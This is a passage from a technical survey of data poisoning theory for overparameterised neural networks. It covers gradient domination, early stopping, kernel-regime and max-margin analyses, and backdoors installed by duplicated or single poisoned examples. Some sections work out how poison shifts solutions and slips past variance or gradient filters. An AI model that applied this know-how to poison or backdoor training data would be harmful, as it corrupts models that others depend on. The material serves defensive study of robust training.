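With γ = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.005 if μ = 1 and at most 0.5 if μ = 0.01. For squared error with targets of +1 and −1, a model that always predicts zero has a loss of 0.5, so the second bound does not rule it out.

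Overparameterised networks need an inequality of this kind because their minima usually form curved sets. *Fit without fear* (2021) points out that gradient domination is compatible with such sets and convexity is not. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, prove that the loss of an overparameterised model is typically not convex in any neighbourhood of a global minimum. (They are not the teams behind the label-corruption filter or the random-label experiments.)

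For squared error summed over the examples, the earlier bound of γ²/(2s²) is gradient domination with μ = s², where s is the smallest singular value of J, the matrix of the predictions' derivatives with respect to the parameters. Equivalently, μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel JJᵀ. In the model that predicts uv·x, μ is u² + v², which equals 1.79 at u = v = 0.946 and 0.02 at u = v = 0.1. This is why the same gradient norm of 0.14 went with a loss of 0.0055 at the first point and 0.49 at the second.

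### Why width helps

Suppose we replace the single pair of weights with k pairs, so that the model predicts (u₁v₁ + … + u_k v_k)·x/√k, and draw every weight from a standard normal distribution. Then μ is the sum of all the squared weights divided by k, which is about 2 at the start. With k = 10,000, the initial weights are about 141 units from the bad stationary point at the origin, and they would have to move at least 41 units before μ fell below 1. If the initial prediction is zero, the weights need to move only about 0.7 units to fit the target.

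In the wide model, μ is still at least 1.2 after the 30-unit drift described earlier, so a clean gradient norm of 0.14 still implies a clean loss below 0.01.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version for networks with L hidden layers and smooth activations. Gradient domination holds in a ball of radius R around a random start if the width is at least of order

n · R^(6L+2) / (λ₀ − μ)²,

up to logarithms, where n is the number of examples and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ at the start. In a very wide network with a linear output layer, the second derivatives of the predictions are so small that J barely changes within the ball. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which researchers call the kernel regime. The proof excludes ReLU units, although Liu and colleagues expect the result to hold for them too.

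Without an attacker, gradient descent provably stays inside the ball. An attacker can push the weights out of the ball along directions in which the clean loss is flat, and the theorem does not apply there. Doubling the ball's radius R requires 256 times the width with one hidden layer and about a million times the width with three.

The constant μ can also be very small. For the average loss, μ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ divided by n, and that eigenvalue is at most the squared norm of one prediction's derivatives, averaged over the examples. If this average is 1 and there are 50,000 examples, μ is at most 0.00002. With γ = 0.1, the bound on the optimisation gap is then at least 250.

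### The same guarantee for every set of labels

The matrix JJᵀ depends on the inputs and the weights but not on the labels, so if its smallest eigenvalue is positive throughout the ball, gradient domination holds for true labels, random labels and labels the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent then converges to a global minimum of whatever loss it is run on. On a poisoned training set, the network fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, as the poisoned SVHN network did, so its clean training loss and clean gradient are both zero.

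In the kernel regime, we can write down what the poison does. If the network's predictions start at zero, its prediction on a fresh input x after it has fitted all the labels y is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (JJᵀ)⁻¹ y,

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. Each label thus has a fixed weight in the prediction at x, and a wrong label matters to the extent of its weight. A bound on test error needs some assumption that keeps the total effect of the wrong labels small, and gradient domination does not provide one.

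### Early stopping on clustered data

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, assume that the inputs form K tight clusters of similar size and that the inputs in each cluster share a true label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and δ is the smallest difference between two class labels. An adversary may change up to a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster in any way, but cannot change the inputs. This fraction is a quarter for two classes labelled −1 and 1, and about 2.8% for ten evenly spaced classes.

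The network has one hidden layer with smooth activations. Its width must be at least of order K² to K⁴, depending on how the cluster centres are arranged, but need not grow with n. Li and colleagues prove that, after at most about K steps of gradient descent, the network predicts the true label for every input near a centre. The step count holds up to constants that depend on how well the network distinguishes the centres. Under their assumptions, the clean test error is therefore zero, and the weights have stayed near their starting values.

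For example, suppose a cluster contains 100 training examples with the true label +1, and the attacker changes ten of the labels to −1. Suppose also that the diagonal entries of JJᵀ are 1.01 and the rest are 1, so the network barely distinguishes the inputs. The matrix then has one eigenvalue of about 100, for the direction in which all the predictions move together, and 99 eigenvalues of 0.01, for directions in which they move relative to one another.

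With a step size of 0.005 on the summed loss, each step halves the error along the first direction but reduces the error along the others by only 0.005%. The predictions start at zero and reach 0.8, the mean of the corrupted labels, within about ten steps. Since 0.8 is closer to +1 than to −1, the network classifies all 100 examples correctly, including the ten with changed labels. The predictions on those ten turn negative only after nearly 12,000 steps.

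A test based on the clean gradient would rank these two networks the wrong way round. The stopped network predicts 0.8 instead of 1 on the 90 clean examples, so the gradient of their average loss has norm 0.2. If training continues until the network has fitted the wrong labels too, the clean gradient is zero. (In this cluster, a fresh input that is equally similar to all the training inputs gets 0.8 in both cases, an instance of the benign overfitting covered in the next section.)

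The example also shows a conflict between the two theories. The eigenvalues of 0.01 slow the fitting of wrong labels, but they make the gradient domination bound on the clean loss useless, since it is 45 when γ = 0.1. Raising the eigenvalues to 1 would lower the bound to 0.45, but the network's output on the ten changed examples would then turn negative after about 120 steps.

Li and colleagues also prove that the weights of a randomly initialised network must move far from their initial values to fit wrong labels. To fit two inputs that are a distance ε₀ apart and have labels differing by δ, the weights must move a distance of order δ/ε₀. If the inputs in a cluster are identical, no network can fit different labels for them, so early stopping is unnecessary.

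In an experiment on MNIST, a network with 4.8 million parameters fitted nearly all the corrupted labels after 200 epochs, and its test accuracy fell. With early stopping, test accuracy stayed high, and the network gave about 100% of the training images their true labels even when half of the labels had been replaced at random.

Random replacement spreads the errors evenly across clusters, but an attacker can concentrate them. With 100 clusters of equal size, an attacker who controls 1% of all the labels can change every label in one cluster, which exceeds the theorem's limit. The damage may still be modest. For two classes, the limit is a quarter of a cluster's labels, so this attacker can exceed it in at most 4% of the clusters. The defender would also have to choose the stopping time using held-out data, because it depends on cluster centres that the defender doesn't know.

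### A bound on test error that limits the width

Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, bound the clean test error of a two-layer ReLU network without assuming clustered data. They train only the hidden layer's weights, using SGD on the logistic loss with one example per step and one pass through the data.

Their main assumption is that the two classes are separable by a margin in the features that an infinitely wide network has at its random start. Formally, some function v with ‖v(z)‖ ≤ 1 satisfies

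y · E_z[⟨v(z), x⟩ · 1(z·x ≥ 0)] ≥ ν

for almost every clean example (x, y), where z is a random Gaussian weight vector, the inputs have norm 1 and ν > 0 is the margin. The indicator 1(z·x ≥ 0) records whether a unit with weights z is active on x. Since half of all such units are active on any given input, ν can be at most ½. The assumption also implies that the clean labels contain no noise.

Wang and colleagues consider three attacks. In two of them, the attacker shifts the inputs and leaves the labels alone, either with a small total shift S or with a very small shift per example. In the third, labels flip at random with some probability. For the first and the third, the average test error over the pass is at most of order

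(ln²(√n/4) + ln n) / (√n · ν²).

With very small shifts per example, n replaces √n in the denominator.

The table compares the attacks with the attack that Li and colleagues allow. It leaves out constants and logarithms. Here d is the input dimension and m is the width.

| Result | What the attacker changes | How much | Near the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Labels, of his choice | Up to δ/8 of each cluster | Yes, if stopped early |
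| Wang and colleagues, small total shift | Inputs | ν²√n in total, ν/√d per example | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, tiny shifts | Inputs | 1/√(md) per example, any number of examples | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, label flips | Labels, at random | About √n labels | Yes |

These budgets are small. With 50,000 examples, √n is about 224, or 0.45% of the labels, and the percentage shrinks as the dataset grows. The theorem therefore does not cover a fixed contamination fraction when n is large. None of the three attackers is allowed to add examples.

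To check how strong the bounds are, we set the hidden constants to 1 and the failure probability to 1%. Even with the largest possible margin, ν = ½, the first bound on test error is 62% for 50,000 examples, and reaching 10% takes about seven million. The bound for tiny shifts is about 0.3%, but the width must be at least of order ln²n/ν⁸, here about 34,000 units. At that width, each shift to a 784-pixel image can be at most about 0.02% of the image's norm. With ν = 0.1, the required width is over ten billion units.

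The theorems also need an upper limit on the width m, because the proof has to bound the difference between the loss on a poisoned input and the loss on the original. For the small-total-shift attack, Wang and colleagues' bound on this difference grows with √m, so the proof allows less shift when the network is wider. The width can be at most of order n/(ν⁴S²). This upper limit must be at least as large as the lower limit on the width, so S can be at most about ν²√n.

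This upper limit may partly reflect a loose proof. At random initialisation, the hidden units' contributions to the effect of a shift mostly cancel, so the effect does not grow with m. Wang and colleagues say that their theory does not prove that extreme width is harmful. But when they trained convolutional networks between 10 and 100,000 units wide on poisoned MNIST and CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy rose with width, levelled off and then fell, whereas without poison it kept rising.

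Their proof bounds test error without using stationarity. SGD uses each training example only once, so the network's loss on an example just before the update measures its performance on fresh data. This no longer holds after the first pass, because the network has already seen every example.

### Poisoned inputs in a kernel model

An attacker who controls the inputs as well as the labels can defeat early stopping. If the attacker adds 500 identical examples with the same wrong label, they contribute an eigenvalue of about 500 to JJᵀ, so gradient descent fits them about 500 times as fast as a single isolated example. Because these examples look like a cluster, the network learns them as quickly as it learns real clusters.

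Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, calculates the effect of such copies in kernel ridge regression, which he uses as a model of wide networks. With M copies at an input ζ, the prediction at a nearby input x₀ moves by

k(x₀, ζ) · y_t · M / (nλ + k(ζ, ζ)·M),

where y_t is the attacker's label and λ is the ridge penalty. The formula assumes that the clean examples have little influence near x₀. With kernel values of 1 and nλ = 50, fifty copies move the prediction halfway to the attacker's label, and 500 copies, 1% of a dataset of 50,000, move it 91% of the way.

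This mainly describes a backdoor, where the attacker wants wrong answers on inputs that contain a trigger. If the kernel between ζ and ordinary inputs is close to zero, the clean test error hardly changes. To raise it, the attacker has to place copies where clean inputs occur and outnumber the clean examples there. With a kernel this local, poisoning 1% of the training data can flip the predictions on roughly 1% of the distribution. In the two-weight example, by contrast, the poison changed a weight that affected every test input.

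Granziol's proposed defence penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. He proves that in the kernel model a stronger penalty always worsens the fit to the training data. In a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR images, the penalty reduced the success of the attack but also lowered test accuracy. The penalty worked better with data augmentation. Training for five times as many epochs improved the fit but also made the poison more effective.

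### How fast the damage grows with the amount of poison

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, ask how the loss on fresh clean data grows with the contamination fraction ε. They first consider a smooth loss with a single isolated minimum, where the second-derivative matrix H has only positive eigenvalues. If g is the poison's average gradient at the clean minimum and the training and evaluation losses are the same function, the loss rises by about

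½ε² · gᵀH⁻¹g.

This agrees with the gradient domination bound. At the new minimum, the clean gradient has norm of about ε‖g‖, and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. With ‖g‖ = 10 and ε = 1%, the clean loss again increases by at most 0.005 for μ = 1 and 0.5 for μ = 0.01. Halving the poisoned fraction ε reduces the increase to a quarter.

An overparameterised network has flat directions, so H has eigenvalues of zero and the formula does not apply. In the two-weight example, the poison eventually moves w₂ to 10 for any ε above zero. A smaller ε only slows the drift, so after enough training the damage does not depend on ε.

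Halder and colleagues also solve a regression model in which a few rare examples carry much of the signal. The defender limits the influence of each example with a threshold. A higher threshold keeps more of the clean signal but lets poisoned examples do more harm. Let q be a parameter that is higher when large values are rarer. With the best threshold, the damage grows like ε^(q/(q+2)) if the ratio of parameters to examples stays fixed as ε shrinks. If there are many clean examples per parameter, it grows like ε^(2−2/q).

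For q = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1. If the constants are equal, a contamination fraction of 1% does ten times as much damage with exponent ½ as with exponent 1 (0.1 against 0.01). When there are few clean examples per parameter, one poisoned example can determine a parameter by itself, whereas many clean examples dilute its effect. The ordering reverses for q below about 1.24, where extreme values are very common.

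### Networks that learn features

The weights of real networks can move much further during training than the kernel regime allows. In the wide version of the two-weight model, training moved the weights by about 0.5% of their norm. In the random-label experiments described earlier, the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on clean data from a random start moved by 95% of their final norm. The theorems of Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do not cover movement that large.

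Liu and colleagues prove that gradient domination still holds when the network has a nonlinear output layer, even though JJᵀ then changes during training. But the constant μ is multiplied by the square of the output function's smallest slope. For a logistic output with a score of 10, that slope is about 0.000045, so μ is about 500 million times smaller than for a linear output.

Li and colleagues also found some evidence for the pattern behind early stopping. They computed the singular values of J for a network with about 270,000 parameters on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest, so the network could learn a few directions quickly and many others only slowly. The distribution looked similar before and after training, but this does not show that the fast directions stayed the same.

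Granziol found that a network's features can change in the attacker's favour during training. In a residual network trained with 1% poison, images of other classes that contained the trigger moved close to the target class in the last layer of features, although they still looked like their own class in pixel space. The similarity between two images cannot change in this way if the kernel stays fixed at initialisation.

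Halder and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic around a late checkpoint, after the network has already learned features, so they do not need to assume that it stays near its random start. Their theory is meant to explain pre-training runs in which they replaced part of the data with random poison and measured the relative increase in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on clean text. In models of up to several hundred million parameters, the increase followed a non-integer power of ε. During training, the exponent fell from about 1 towards 0 in the smaller models, so the amount of poison mattered less and less, but it rose above 1 in the larger ones.

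Halder and colleagues call the link between their solvable model and these runs a hypothesis. Their poison fractions were larger than those in backdoor research, and they warn that the power law may not hold for much smaller fractions.

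## Implicit bias: which solution training picks when the data are poisoned

An overparameterised model can fit the clean training data with many different parameter settings, and gradient domination does not distinguish between them. For some models, theorems about implicit bias identify the exact solution that gradient descent reaches, and sometimes that solution has low test error. But if an attacker adds examples, the theorems identify a solution for the poisoned set, and if a robust estimate replaces the average gradient, they no longer apply. A small clean gradient at the end of either run does not restore the guarantee, because the clean gradient is zero at every exact fit to the clean data, including those with high test error.

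### Least-norm solutions of linear regression

In linear regression with more features than examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues recall in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that gradient descent from zero weights converges to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. The gradient of the squared loss on an example (x, y) is (w·x − y)x, a multiple of x, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of the training inputs. Any other exact solution differs from the limit by a vector v at right angles to every training input, so by Pythagoras its squared norm is larger by ‖v‖².

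Lyu and Li (2019) note in their review of earlier work that gradient descent converges to the solution nearest its starting point (*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*).

Both statements apply to the two-weight example. On the clean data alone, training from (0, 0) leads to (1, 0), which makes no test errors, and w₂ stays at zero throughout. With the 100 poisoned examples included, the least-norm solution is (1, 10), which has a test error of 46%. The theorem holds exactly in both cases. The nearest-solution result also explains why removing the poison at w₂ = 9.5 did not undo the drift, because (1, 9.5) already fits the clean data exactly.

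A single poisoned example can change which solution training picks. Suppose the least-norm clean solution's prediction differs by r from the poisoned example's target, and let q be the distance from the poisoned input to the space spanned by the clean inputs. Adding the example moves the least-norm solution by a distance of |r|/q. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in this formula, and for a given r, the shift grows as the poisoned input gets closer to that space. More clean examples slow the attack down, because a single poisoned example contributes only 1/n of the average gradient. With a step size of 0.1, n = 10,000 and q = 1, the weights need about 100,000 steps to cover 63% of the distance to the new solution.

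The proof relies on every update being a linear combination of the clean inputs. A robust gradient estimate breaks this step because its error can point outside the span of those inputs. The drift rule then limits how far the weights can move.

### Weight decay in the two-weight example

Weight decay gives the model a preference for small weights that does not depend on the path. With a decay strength of λ, training on the poisoned set settles where

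w₁ = 0.99 / (0.99 + λ) and w₂ = 0.1 / (0.01 + λ).

The table gives the result for several values of λ, with the attack still running.

| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Clean gradient norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 46.0% |
| 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 9.52 | 0.0005 | 45.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.01 | 42.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.908 | 0.909 | 0.092 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.497 | 0.099 | 0.503 | below 0.001% |

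The test error falls as the clean gradient grows, so a defender who chose the model with the smallest clean gradient would choose the one with the highest test error. Weight decay helps here by keeping the model away from the stationary points of the clean loss.

With λ = 0.1, w₂ shrinks by 1% per step once the defender removes the poison. The test error falls to 4.9% after 50 steps and 0.3% after 100, while w₁ hardly changes.

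By the same calculation, an estimation error of at most b can push the weights no more than b/λ from zero along any direction where the clean gradient is always zero, however long training runs. With b = 0.1, this bound is 1 for λ = 0.1 and 200 for λ = 0.0005, the value used in the random-label experiments. A typical penalty may therefore be far too weak to limit the drift during an attack.

Weight decay can also help an attacker. Suppose that the clean inputs are (±0.1, 0) with labels ±1, and that 1% of the training examples are poison with input (0, 10) and target 10. In test inputs, the second coordinate has standard deviation 0.1. Without decay, training ends at weights (w₁, w₂) = (10, 1) and makes almost no test errors. With λ = 0.1, it ends at about (0.90, 0.91) and the test error is 16%. The penalty shrinks w₁ by a factor of 11 because the clean inputs are small, but leaves w₂ almost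 unchanged because the poisoned inputs are large. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) studies a related model, in which the poison adds one direction of adjustable strength to random data. The large inputs make the attack easier to detect, because each poisoned gradient has norm 100 at the start and a variance filter with σ = 1 would flag it.

### The maximum-margin direction

Classification with the logistic loss has no least-norm solution, because on separable data the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Only the direction of the weights affects the predicted classes. Soudry and colleagues prove that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution

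ŵ = the shortest w with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The theorem holds from any starting point if the data are linearly separable, the loss is smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail (such as the logistic loss), and the step size is small and fixed. It holds because each example's gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin. After long training, only the examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, still contribute, and the weights grow along a combination of them.

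Soudry and colleagues stress that this bias is specific to gradient descent and that adaptive optimisers such as Adam change it. Coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, leads to a different maximum-margin solution. Replacing the average gradient with a robust estimate also changes the algorithm, so the theorem does not automatically apply to the defended run.

The maximum-margin solution helps explain generalisation because standard bounds imply that predictors with a large margin generalise well (*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, 2022). Those bounds assume that the training and test examples come from the same distribution, and poisoning breaks that assumption.

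### One poisoned example

Take clean examples at (1, 0) with label +1 and at (−1, 0) with label −1, and add a single poisoned example at (0.1, 1) with label −1. The classifier has no constant term, so its boundary passes through the origin. The clean examples require w₁ ≥ 1. The poisoned one requires −(0.1w₁ + w₂) ≥ 1, or w₂ ≤ −1 − 0.1w₁. The shortest vector that meets both conditions is

ŵ = (1, −1.1).

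At test time the second coordinate is again a standard normal number. The classifier gets an input wrong when 1.1x₂ outweighs the first coordinate, which has probability Φ(−1/1.1), or 18%. Without the poison, the maximum-margin solution is (1, 0) and the test error is zero. The smallest margin divided by the norm of the weights falls only from 1 to 0.67, so the margin on the poisoned set is a poor indicator of the test error.

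Extra copies of the clean examples add no new conditions, so they don't change the limit, but they do change how fast training approaches it. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss falls like 1/t with the number of steps t, while the direction approaches its limit only like 1/ln t. Their formula for the residual gives the approximate test errors below, for a step size of 0.1 on the average loss.

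| Clean examples | After a million steps | After a billion steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8% | 17.3% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| 10,000 | below 0.1% | 4.7% | 18.2% |

With 10,000 clean examples, the test error takes about 35 trillion steps to reach 10%. This slow convergence protects the defender, but some training schedules remove the protection. Lyu and Li raised the step size as the loss fell, which made the margin of an MNIST network grow much faster. In this example, if we divide a step size of 0.1 by the current loss, the test error reaches 10% after roughly 550 steps.

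The same slowness affects recovery. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out that the maximum-margin direction, unlike the solution of a regression, does not depend on the starting point. Deleting the poison and training on the clean data therefore eventually corrects the direction. In the run with two clean examples, the weights after a million steps are about (11, −11.4). The clean examples never change w₂, so the model recovers only as w₁ grows. With an ordinary fixed step size, reducing the test error to 1% takes more than three trillion further steps. Dividing the step size by the loss cuts this to about 160 steps.

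A variance filter may not remove the poisoned example. The second component of its gradient is never larger than 1, so among 10,001 examples it raises the variance in that direction by at most about 0.0001. A filter with σ = 0.01 or more would never remove it. A filter with a smaller σ would remove it early in training, while its gradient is still large, but could fail to remove it at the end, when every gradient is close to zero. A filter that discards the examples with the largest gradients would do better, because late in training the poisoned gradient is about as large as all the clean gradients combined, or about 10,000 times a typical one. With real data, hard clean examples also have large gradients, and such a filter could discard those instead.

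*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can also install a backdoor, with high probability, in linear classifiers, linear regressors and deep ReLU networks. The attacker needs to know only general properties of the data, such as a bound on the size of the inputs, not individual training examples. The paper treats evading filters as a separate, open problem.

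### Homogeneous networks and KKT points

Lyu and Li extend the margin result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without bias terms are an example. They consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the summed logistic loss falls below ln 2, the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the margin, measured relative to the size of the weights, never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches a KKT point of the problem

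minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·Φ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ is the vector of all weights and Φ is the network's output. A KKT point satisfies the first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions for a constrained optimum. Here they require θ to be a non-negative combination of the vectors yᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) for the examples whose margin is exactly 1.

The poisoned examples impose constraints just as the clean ones do. The theorem also applies only after the network has fitted all of them, so it doesn't cover a run in which a defence keeps the network from learning the poison.

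Even on clean data, a KKT point is only a kind of stationary point. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, compare proving convergence to a KKT point with proving that training reaches a zero gradient, without showing that the point is a minimum. They prove that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the maximum margin. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they construct a dataset on which gradient flow from a random start has a positive probability of converging to a direction that is not even a local optimum of the margin problem.

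For example, suppose the inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labeled +1, and the network has two ReLU units. The first unit starts out pointing straight up, with a positive output weight, and is active on both inputs. The second points straight down and is active on neither, so it receives no gradient and never moves. The first unit grows without limit, and the second becomes negligible relative to it. A margin of 1 on both inputs requires a squared weight norm of 8 with this single unit, but only about 3.9 with two units, each aligned with one of the inputs. Tilting the first unit slightly and adding a tiny second unit that points sideways also lowers the required norm, so the KKT point is not a local optimum.

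Vardi and colleagues guarantee a local optimum if the network has no shared weights and every hidden unit receives a nonzero input on every training example. This guarantee fails for networks with shared weights, such as convolutional ones.

### Benign overfitting with flipped labels

A model can sometimes fit wrong labels exactly and still classify new inputs well, which is called benign overfitting. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) prove this in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* for a network with one hidden layer of any width and a smoothed leaky ReLU activation. Each input is a cluster centre, +μ or −μ depending on its true label, plus noise in p dimensions. A small constant fraction η of the labels may be flipped, and the probability of a flip can depend on the input.

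Their main conditions, leaving out constants, are

- p ≥ n‖μ‖² and p ≥ n² ln(n/δ), where n is the number of examples and δ the probability of failure
- ‖μ‖² ≥ ln(n/δ)
- small enough initial weights and step size.

Gradient descent then fits every training label, and the error on test examples with the same label noise is at most

η + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp))

for a constant C. The first term comes from the wrong test labels. The error against the true labels is therefore close to zero if n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than p. Unlike the kernel results, this theorem allows the weights to move arbitrarily far from their starting values.

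With 1,000 examples, δ = 1% and a constant of 1, the dimension condition requires about 11.5 million input dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks requires a dimension far above the number of examples. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) extends the range of settings in which benign overfitting provably happens for linear maximum-margin classifiers.

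In high dimension, any two training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the network can fit a wrong label without much effect on its other predictions, and the losses of all the examples fall at about the same rate. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) shows that for nearly orthogonal data, the KKT conditions alone imply that the predictor behaves almost like a uniform average of the examples, which a few flipped labels change little.

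This also explains why it matters that the attacker cannot choose the inputs. In a linear model with nearly orthogonal inputs, the maximum-margin solution is approximately the sum of yᵢxᵢ/‖xᵢ‖², so a short input gets a large weight. Suppose there are 100 clean examples in 100,000 dimensions, with ‖μ‖² = 100, so that the inputs have a norm of about 316. A rough calculation gives a test error of 0.1% with correct labels and 0.7% with ten of them flipped. If the labels are all correct but the attacker adds one poisoned input of norm 10, at right angles to μ, the test error in the limit of long training is about 17%, or about 46% if the norm is 1. A filter that looks for large gradients would miss the poisoned example at the start of training, when its gradient is smaller than those of the clean examples.

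Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result for a stronger label attack that does not depend on the optimiser. The attacker sees all the inputs and changes up to m of the n labels by a bounded amount. The learner picks parameters uniformly at random from all those that fit every label, including the changed ones, in a ReLU network of width W and depth D. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can represent the true function, the share of fresh inputs with a noticeably wrong prediction is at most of order

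W(wD + m)d/n,

up to logarithms. The proof uses the fact that one good small network corresponds to a large volume of good parameter settings in the big one, much as in the volume hypothesis.

With a fixed contamination fraction ε and a suitable depth, the bound becomes roughly Wε, where W is the width. For ε = 1% and a width of 100, the bound is about 1, so it rules out nothing. Madhow and Wang describe the random learner as infeasible to implement, and the result does not show that gradient descent on poisoned data would choose a typical fit.

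### Stable minima at large step sizes

Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η, so a large step size rules out sharp solutions. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this to regression with a single input variable, noisy labels and one hidden layer. At a stable solution, a weighted measure of how much the slope of the fitted function changes is at most about 1/η, plus terms for the noise and the error. This keeps the function from bending sharply enough to pass through every noisy label. However wide the network is, fitting all n labels would require a step size of order 1/n², which is one millionth for 1,000 examples and a constant of 1.

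Away from the ends of the data, the squared error then shrinks like n^(−4/5), close to the best possible rate. This assumes that training brings the loss below the noise level, which Qiao and colleagues observe in experiments but do not prove. Their theorem also assumes that no attacker chose the noise. The guarantee suggests some protection against isolated wrong labels, which can be fit only with a sharp spike, but less against a block of consistent wrong labels.

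The protection weakens quickly as the input dimension grows. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, prove that stable solutions still generalise as n grows, but that their worst-case error shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) in d dimensions. At that rate, halving the error takes about 45 times as many examples for d = 10 and about 10¹⁵ times as many for d = 100. In one of their experiments, gradient descent with a large step size had a mean squared error of 1.105, compared with 0.055 for training with an ℓ2 penalty. The large-step network had units with large weights that were active on very few inputs, a pattern they call neural shattering.

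Their measure of complexity makes it possible to estimate how cheaply a network can fit poison. A unit's contribution to it is at most

(share of examples on which the unit is active)² × (its average output on them) × √(1 + R²),

where R is the largest input norm. Suppose the poison makes up 1% of the data, some half-space separates it from the clean inputs, and R = 1. A unit that is active only on the poison and shifts the output there by 2 contributes at most about 0.0003. With a step size of 0.1 and no training error, the limit is 9.5. A stable network can therefore fit this poison easily. The damage to the clean test error depends on how many fresh clean inputs also activate the unit, and the stability condition does not limit that number.

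In one dimension, a half-space is everything to the left or right of a point, so it can isolate poison only at the ends of the data. In high dimensions, half-spaces can cut off many more groups of points. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) shows that how much the step size helps depends on the shape of the data. If the inputs lie in a few m-dimensional subspaces, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithms, whatever the full dimension. If they lie on a sphere, a half-space can separate each input from the others, and the paper constructs networks that fit every label exactly and still satisfy the stability condition. On such data, a large step size does not rule out solutions that have memorised the attacker's labels.
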